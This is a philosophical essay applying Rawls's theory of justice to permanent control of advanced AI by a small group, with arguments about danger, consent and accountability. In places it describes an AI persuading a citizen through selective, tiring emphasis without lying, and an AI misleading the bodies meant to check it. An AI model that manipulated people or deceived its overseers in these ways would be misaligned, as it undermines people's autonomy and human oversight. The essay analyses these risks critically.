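A subtler AI could persuade her without lying. It could tell her many true stories about foolish voters, then wait until she was tired to mention the best arguments against the controllers, briefly and dully. She would believe nothing false about history and could give reasons for her opinion, but she would have no grounds for thinking she had heard the strongest objections. Rawls's definitions of illusion and delusion don't quite cover her case, because the distortion is in what she noticed and what she missed.

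The AI could also teach her well, giving her the strongest arguments on both sides, encouraging her to talk to people who disagreed, and telling her where the controllers had an interest in her answer. If she then concluded that a few people should rule permanently, nothing in Rawls's account of false consciousness would discredit her view. She would be honoring the arrangement, and critics should accept that some people might do so.

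However, the last two conversations might feel exactly the same to her. Either way, she would come away with true beliefs and a sense that she had thought the matter through. To find out which conversation she had had, she would need advice from someone whose tools the controllers didn't run, or a way to inspect the AI that didn't rely on the controllers' word. As AI becomes more persuasive, her sincerity becomes weaker evidence, even to her, of which conversation took place.

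In an essay published after his death in 2003, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count in favor of a power if that same power produced the acceptance. He was writing about coercive power, and a patient, friendly AI isn't coercive in the usual sense, but his reasoning applies here too. If the controllers can produce approval whenever they want it, the approval is evidence only of that ability, not of their right to rule.

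The honest teacher doesn't violate this principle in the same way, because the controllers would not have chosen her conclusion for her. The controllers could make this easier to believe by letting independent groups build and run the AI systems people used to discuss politics. Those groups would have real influence over opinion, and the controllers would have to tolerate a population that might come to reject them. Controllers who were sure of keeping power forever could allow this without fear of losing it, but they might not want to.

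### Every society shapes its members

A defender of concentrated control could fairly object that if upbringing discredits the boat builder's approval of the controllers, it should also discredit a democrat's approval of elections. Democracies teach children to admire their constitutions, and hardly anyone raised in a democracy came to value voting by comparing it neutrally with the alternatives.

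Rawls supposes that people who grow up in a just society will get their idea of themselves as citizens largely from its public culture, and he counts on this to make the society stable. So he can't object merely because the controllers would influence what people believe.

The objection also applies to the experimental evidence. Brown University students who cooperated more under a fine they had voted for may have done so because their society had taught them to respect votes. In 2001 Joel Brockner and colleagues reported that having little voice bothered people less in countries such as China and Mexico, where large differences in power seemed more acceptable, than in the United States or Germany. It might bother people even less after centuries of concentrated control. The parties therefore can't assume that people will always value having a say as much as they do today.

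One can still ask what people can do once they discover where their attitudes came from. A Danish teenager who realizes that her school taught her to value elections can read critics of democracy, argue with her teacher, and later vote for someone who wants to change the curriculum. Her parents, her church and several rival parties have also tried to influence her, but they disagree with one another, and none of them can make sure that she hears only its side.

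The boat builder's daughter could read the critics and argue with her teacher too. But if she concluded that the schools and the AI had portrayed the controllers too favorably, she couldn't change either without the controllers' permission, even if every other parent and pupil agreed with her. The people who shaped her upbringing would have a permanent interest in its result, and nobody could replace them.

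Powerful people and institutions shape public opinion in democracies too. The difference is one of degree, and some democracies allow too much of this influence in some areas. Governments write textbooks, rich people buy newspapers, and a few companies decide how AI systems used by hundreds of millions of people discuss politics. If one party controlled every school, newspaper and AI system in a country, its election victories would be very weak evidence of what people accepted, even if officials counted every vote honestly.

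## What if every alternative is as dangerous?

So far, the parties have been able to fall back on shared control, which lowers incomes in the thousand-person example but kills no one. The best reply for a defender of concentrated control is that the example understates the danger of shared control. If many people can direct very capable AI, one of them may use it to design a plague, or a race between rival groups may lead to war. No option would then be safe, and a comfortable life without a say might be the best anyone could guarantee the boat builder and her daughter.

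### The case for keeping dangerous technology in few hands

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known general version of this worry. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes his main thought experiment. In it, the physicist Leo Szilard realizes that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might then ban nuclear physics or try to get rid of all glass. Societies might break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can find the materials for another bomb.

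Luckily, nuclear bombs turned out to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology we will no longer be so lucky, and civilization will almost certainly be doomed unless it has far better means of preventing crimes and making countries cooperate. The Next Web (2019) points out that he doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, only that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

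Rawls is optimistic about part of this, because he thinks people's inclination to injustice depends largely on their institutions. A just society would then have fewer violent fanatics. But if one person in ten million would set off such a bomb, there are about 800 such people in the world. Even if just institutions reformed 99 percent of them, eight would remain, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

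80,000 Hours describes how the worry applies to AI. A developer without competitors would have no commercial pressure to skimp on safety. If one country held all the power, the great powers could not go to war with each other. If only one group had AI that could help design biological weapons, far fewer people could misuse it.

A defender of concentrated control needs a stronger conclusion than Bostrom's. In the passage that *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom* reproduces, he finds a reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, though other considerations could outweigh it. He doesn't conclude there that a few people should rule without anyone being able to remove them.

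### What Rawls concedes

The defender can start from Rawls's concession that if every option carried similar risks, "the problem of the strains of commitment would have to be waived." Thirty years later, in a footnote to *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls says that if people could not keep any of the available agreements, the original position would not be well posed, because nobody could promise anything in good faith.

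These two remarks have different consequences. If the parties waive the problem, they choose without this test and might choose concentrated control. The waiver would remove an objection to concentrated control but give them no reason to choose it, and they would still have to consider Rawls's other reasons, including self-respect. If the original position is not well posed, however, the parties can't agree to anything. The controllers could then claim that their rule was necessary, but not that free and equal people would have agreed to it.

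Rawls also has a more permissive fallback theory, which he calls the general conception of justice. It requires a society to distribute liberty, opportunity, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect equally, unless an unequal distribution of any of them benefits everyone. The two principles, which give priority to liberty, are a special case of it for reasonably favorable conditions. The general conception by itself would let people give up some political rights for a large enough economic gain. Rawls thinks it makes sense to rule out such exchanges in most conditions, but he says of his own distinctions and rankings that "there are surely circumstances in which they fail."

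A defender can plausibly say that a world in which any small group could kill everyone is one of those circumstances. The general conception would then permit concentrated control if the 990 people without a say gained more from it than they lost, and survival is a very large gain. But the general conception justifies an inequality only as far as it works to everyone's advantage. If the controllers keep people alive by guarding the laboratories where someone could make a plague, the general conception justifies their authority over the laboratories, but not their authority to dam the boat builder's river, unless that also helps her.

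Even then, Rawls accepts unequal liberty only as a step toward conditions in which everyone can be equally free, so permanent control would still fail his test, though a trusteeship might pass. A defender might answer that in a vulnerable world those conditions will never arrive, and that Rawls elsewhere accepts restrictions due to "more or less permanent conditions of political life." That passage is probably the defender's best support in Rawls. But he means rules of order for public debate and limits on what majorities may decide, which restrict everyone's liberty equally and don't give ten people a power that nobody else has.

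### Whether the danger lifts the test

Read strictly, the waiver doesn't apply to a catastrophe, because Rawls is discussing the risk of ending up in a position where one could not honor the agreement. Someone who dies of an engineered plague under shared control suffers something much worse than losing a vote. But the plague doesn't strain her commitment, since shared control never required her to accept a worse life because others gained by it.

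This should not reassure a party much, since the person she represents wants to stay alive. The danger matters more to another part of the argument, where Rawls says it is essential that his two principles be a satisfactory alternative as well as an available one. Shared control would not be satisfactory if people living under it had a one in three chance of dying in a catastrophe, even if their votes were equal. The defender can therefore deny that the parties have an acceptable alternative, without addressing the waiver.

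The size of the danger is then crucial. If any chance of catastrophe ruled out an arrangement, it would rule out concentrated control too, because the controllers' own AI might escape their control. If concentrated control would cut a person's lifetime risk of dying in a catastrophe from 30 percent to 2 percent, that would be an overwhelming reason in its favor. If it would cut the risk from 3 percent to 2 percent, the difference would be roughly an American's lifetime risk of dying in a road accident. People accept that risk for the convenience of driving, although a road accident, unlike the catastrophe, doesn't kill everyone at once.

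The parties can't estimate such probabilities reliably. This weakens the defender's case more than a critic's, because the defender's case depends on the danger being large, but it doesn't remove the danger.

### What the defender has to show

To get from a dangerous world to permanent concentrated control, the defender has to establish four claims:

1. Catastrophe is much more likely under shared control than under concentrated control.
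2. Nothing short of concentrated control would reduce the danger enough.
3. The control has to be permanent.
4. It has to exclude everyone else from any say.

Suppose a party gives each of the four claims an 80 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are. She should then give the whole case about a 41 percent chance, which is far too high to ignore when the question is whether people survive. But she would be giving up everyone's say forever because of a case that is more likely wrong than right. If she began with a weaker arrangement, people could strengthen it later, provided the catastrophe didn't come first.

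**Is shared control much more dangerous?** 80,000 Hours finds it unclear whether concentrating power would reduce the other risks from AI or increase them. It warns that the people most willing to seize power may have other bad traits, and that even well-meaning rulers would have no incentive to keep looking after people once their position was secure. The race to become the sole controller could also be more dangerous than ordinary competition, because the consequences of losing would be so severe.

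If the defender assumes that the controllers are decent, they must assume the same of voters, and then nobody designs a plague. Some danger would remain, because decent governments that fear one another can still skimp on safety in a race, and careful people have accidents. The defender therefore has a better case if it rests on races and accidents rather than deliberate killing.

**Would anything else work?** The claim that only concentrated control would work is the weakest of the four, because a society can restrict access to a dangerous technology without concentrating authority over the people who have access. In a democracy with nuclear weapons, very few people can launch them, and voters can replace the leader who can order a launch. In the thousand-person example, all 1,000 people could vote to let only ten trained operators use the most capable AI, and could dismiss any operator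 who misused it. A murderer would find it as hard to get access to the AI as under concentrated control.

Besides policing and global government, Bostrom's list of ways to make the world safer, as The Next Web gives it, includes restricting the development of dangerous technology and reducing the number of people with dangerous motives. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a critical essay, adds that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development may not be inevitable. The small number of such people is less reassuring than it sounds, as the 800 bombers illustrate. Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and worries about relying too heavily on governance in response. If governance can go badly wrong, people have a strong reason to want governors they can remove.

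The defender has a good answer to the example of the ten operators. If voters can replace the operators, anyone who can sway 501 voters can get control of the AI, and AI may become very good at swaying voters. The right to remove the operators is therefore a weak point, but abolishing it creates another, because an attacker who corrupted six of the ten would then control the AI permanently. Voters who had made a terrible mistake might still be able to correct it, if they noticed in time. A society could also make dismissal slow and difficult without making it impossible, for example by requiring two votes a year apart.

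It is also possible that shared control would work but governments and companies refuse to try it. Rawls distinguishes this from a situation in which shared control can't work. He calls conditions reasonably favorable if they would make a constitutional democracy possible given the political will. He thinks Germany between 1870 and 1945 had the economy, the technology and the educated citizens for democracy, but not the will. A controller who refuses to submit to any joint authority can't cite its absence as the reason he has to rule alone.

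Shared oversight of AI is at least a subject of political debate in 2026. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement calling for international action against the uncontrolled development of superintelligence, and that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium early in the year. This doesn't show that countries could control AI jointly, but people have hardly tested the alternatives yet. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to prevent extreme concentration of power through AI. Some of the measures it lists, such as auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, would also make it harder for AI to escape human control, and nobody can yet say that such measures have failed.

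Even if every alternative is as dangerous, control may not have to be permanent. The danger might pass, as it would if people developed reliable defenses against engineered diseases. If it didn't pass, people would always need someone to guard against it, but not always the same guards, just as a city always needs a fire department but can dismiss its fire chief. If the danger did end after forty years, the controllers would know first and have the most to lose by announcing it, and nobody else would have the authority to check.

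Rawls discusses an emergency that resembles the defender's. Hostile religious sects are collecting weapons and forming armed bands, so the government makes it a crime to have weapons in one's home. Weapons found in a home are enough to convict its owner, unless the owner can show that somebody else put them there. The law may punish innocent people, but Rawls thinks citizens could still accept it as the lesser of two evils if the penalties were mild, because a civil war would threaten their freedom much more.

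This shows how far Rawls will let a danger restrict liberty, but the law applies to everyone. Each citizen gives up the same freedom and gains the same protection, and the citizens can repeal the law once the sects calm down. A comparable law for AI would forbid everyone, including the ten controllers, to use it to design diseases. It might also put every powerful system under guard, but it wouldn't justify letting the controllers decide what happens to rivers, schools or hospitals.

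The defender may reply that decisions about AI can't be separated this way, because whoever controls an AI that builds dams and runs hospitals also decides about dams and hospitals. But a guard can keep people from tampering with a machine without choosing what it makes. The people of the valley could vote against the dam, and the controllers could have the AI comply, without making the plague any more likely.

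The danger does improve the defender's case in another way, because it gives the controllers a better reason to offer the boat builder. Without it, they could tell her only that she had no say and was rich. If the danger is real, they can tell her that she has no say because her daughter would otherwise probably die. That reason concerns her own good rather than a loss she must accept so that ten people can gain, and she might well be able to affirm an arrangement on that ground.

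To do so sincerely, she has to believe that the danger is real and that it requires her exclusion. Rawls's citizens could see the armed bands in the street, but the boat builder would have to take the controllers' word about the danger, as she would about the guarantee of her income, unless someone independent could examine the evidence. If the examiners reported that the danger had passed, their report would need to have some effect. The more the controllers rely on the danger to justify their rule, the more reason they have to let others check the evidence for it.

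### Between ten rulers and a thousand voters

Societies already give a great deal of power to unelected officials, such as judges and central bankers. Rost observes that this works because legislators can monitor these officials, assess what they do and take the power back. People who controlled AI could be overseen in the same way. There are several possible arrangements between having everyone vote on everything and giving control to ten people whom nobody can overrule.

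| Arrangement | What everyone else can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A few decide, and independent auditors can dismiss them | Get them dismissed, if the auditors answer to the public | The auditors may not understand the AI |
| Several bodies each hold a veto | Block a plan through a body that represents them | Deadlock in an emergency |
| A few decide after consulting everyone else | Object and get a reasoned answer | They can't prevail, even if they all agree |
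| Concentrated control | Write a letter | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Auditing can provide very little accountability. Rost divides accountability into three parts: outsiders can see what an institution does, they can make it justify itself, and someone can impose consequences if the justification is bad. Auditors who can only publish a report provide the first part and perhaps some of the second. The boat builder could read in detail why the controllers were wrong about her river, and they could still build the dam. If the auditors can dismiss the controllers, and people can replace the auditors, she has a say, although a fairly distant one.

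Vetoes reduce the risk of a disastrous decision but also block some good ones. Suppose three bodies examine each of the controllers' plans, and each has a 10 percent chance of missing a serious danger. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only once in a thousand times. But if each also has a 5 percent chance of blocking a good plan, at least one of them will block about 14 percent of the good plans. That is tolerable when the plans are for dams, but blocking a good plan during a fast-moving epidemic could kill a lot of people. In an epidemic, the bodies might therefore let the controllers act at once and review the decision within a month.

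The assumption that their mistakes are independent may well be false. Rost writes about a superintelligent AI that governs people, not people who govern through AI, but one of his findings applies here too. Different checks can fail separately when rulers are only somewhat more capable than the people they rule, but the checks start to fail together when the gap is enormous, because they all depend on the same ability to understand what the ruler is doing. If all three bodies ask the controllers' AI what a plan would do, and it misleads them 10 percent of the time, a dangerous plan gets past all three about once in ten times instead of once in a thousand. The bodies need their own advisers and AI systems for three vetoes to protect people much better than one.

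These arrangements are untested, and a clever enough attacker might get through any of them, but the same is true of concentrated control. A defender of concentrated control therefore needs a reason, beyond the general danger of AI, to think that every one of these arrangements would fail where ten unaccountable people would succeed.

### Where Rawls would place the generous version

In *The Law of Peoples*, a 1999 book about how liberal countries should treat others, Rawls describes a kind of society that consults its members without giving them equal votes. He calls it a decent hierarchical people. It doesn't attack its neighbors, and it protects human rights, including subsistence, personal property, freedom from slavery and a good measure of religious freedom. Its members belong to groups, and a body in a "consultation hierarchy" represents each group when the government makes decisions.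 People have a right to dissent, and officials must address the merits of their complaints and may not dismiss them as incompetent. Judges and officials must sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves a common good, and be willing to defend it publicly in court.

Rawls distinguishes such countries from benevolent absolutisms, which respect most human rights but give their members no meaningful role in political decisions. Concentrated control with transfers is clearly a benevolent absolutism. It provides far more money and personal freedom than Rawls's description requires, but neither would move it into the other category.

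The controllers could try to make the arrangement decent by consulting people. They already answer the boat builder's letters kindly, and they could set up a council for every valley. But in a decent hierarchical society, consultation is part of the basic structure, and officials have to defend their orders before courts. Under concentrated control, no court can bind the controllers, so they could stop consulting people whenever they tired of it. If they accepted courts that could enforce a duty to consult, the arrangement might become decent, but, as with an enforceable guarantee of income, it would no longer be quite the arrangement being tested.

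Would decency in Rawls's sense be enough for people to honor the arrangement? Rawls thinks liberal countries should tolerate and respect decent hierarchical societies, even though he doesn't consider those societies fully just. His test of decency is meant to guide how one country treats another, and he doesn't offer it as something free and equal citizens would choose for themselves. A defender who cites it gives outsiders a reason not to interfere, but there would be no outsiders if the controllers ruled the whole world.

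*Benevolent absolutism* (2014), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, goes further and holds that members of a benevolent absolutism could not voluntarily affirm its principles, simply because they have no say in political decisions. Social cooperation needs some reciprocity in giving reasons as well as in benefits, and political decisions in such a society are entirely one-sided. If this is right, the boat builder can't honor concentrated control, whatever she thinks of it.

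That seems too quick, because people can sincerely affirm rules they had no part in making, as many believers do with divine law. The point about reasons is more convincing. In an emergency, the controllers could give the boat builder excellent reasons for their authority, but they would never have to listen to hers, even if she knew something about the river that their AI had missed.

### Whether hardship shows that an arrangement is wrong

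The defender has one more reply, which doesn't depend on danger. As Jubb noted, human beings may not be very well suited to justice. If concentrated control were the right arrangement, people's difficulty in accepting it might be a sad fact about them, but it wouldn't be evidence against the arrangement.

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *The Fragility of Justice*, Howard (2013) develops this objection against Rawls's related idea that a conception of justice should be stable. Suppose evolution had given people racist inclinations, so that they found integrated societies hard to sustain. It would be perverse to conclude that justice required only "separate but equal" institutions. Howard thinks people should instead design practices that strengthen their sense of justice against their own weaknesses. A defender of concentrated control could likewise recommend practices to counter people's resentment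 of the controllers.

Howard also thinks Rawls's statement that nobody can agree to an outcome she will not be "able to accept" can be read psychologically or morally. On the psychological reading, if a society sacrificed an unpopular minority for the general happiness, the victims' survival instincts would make them resist. Howard prefers the moral reading because the sacrifice would be just as wrong if they didn't resist. On that reading, a person can't accept such a burden and keep her self-respect, given her conviction that her life matters as much as anyone else's.

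A Rawlsian can accept much of this, because Rawls doesn't treat strain as proof of injustice. If he did, he would have to call every option unjust when all of them involved severe strain, and he would have no reason to waive the problem. Strain counts against an arrangement when there is another that everyone could honor. A racist who hates an integrated society keeps all his liberties there, while segregation would demand much more of the people it excluded.

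Rawls also holds that principles of justice should take account of what people are like. He says that philosophers who want moral principles to hold in all possible worlds are studying "the ethics of creation," which seems to him beyond human comprehension. His own theory is only for human beings. On this view, a principle that people could affirm only if they had different minds is a poor choice for them, even if it would suit another species.

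The moral reading makes it harder for the controllers to pass the test by training people to accept their rule. If "able to accept" were only psychological, they could pass it with better schools and a soothing AI. On Howard's reading, they would also have to show that the boat builder could accept her position without thinking that she mattered less than they did. A real emergency would help them show this. A hotel guest can obey a fire marshal without feeling inferior, because the marshal is trying to save her and will leave when the fire is out. It would be harder for her to obey him without feeling inferior if he stayed for good, chose everyone's meals, and let nobody else check for smoke.
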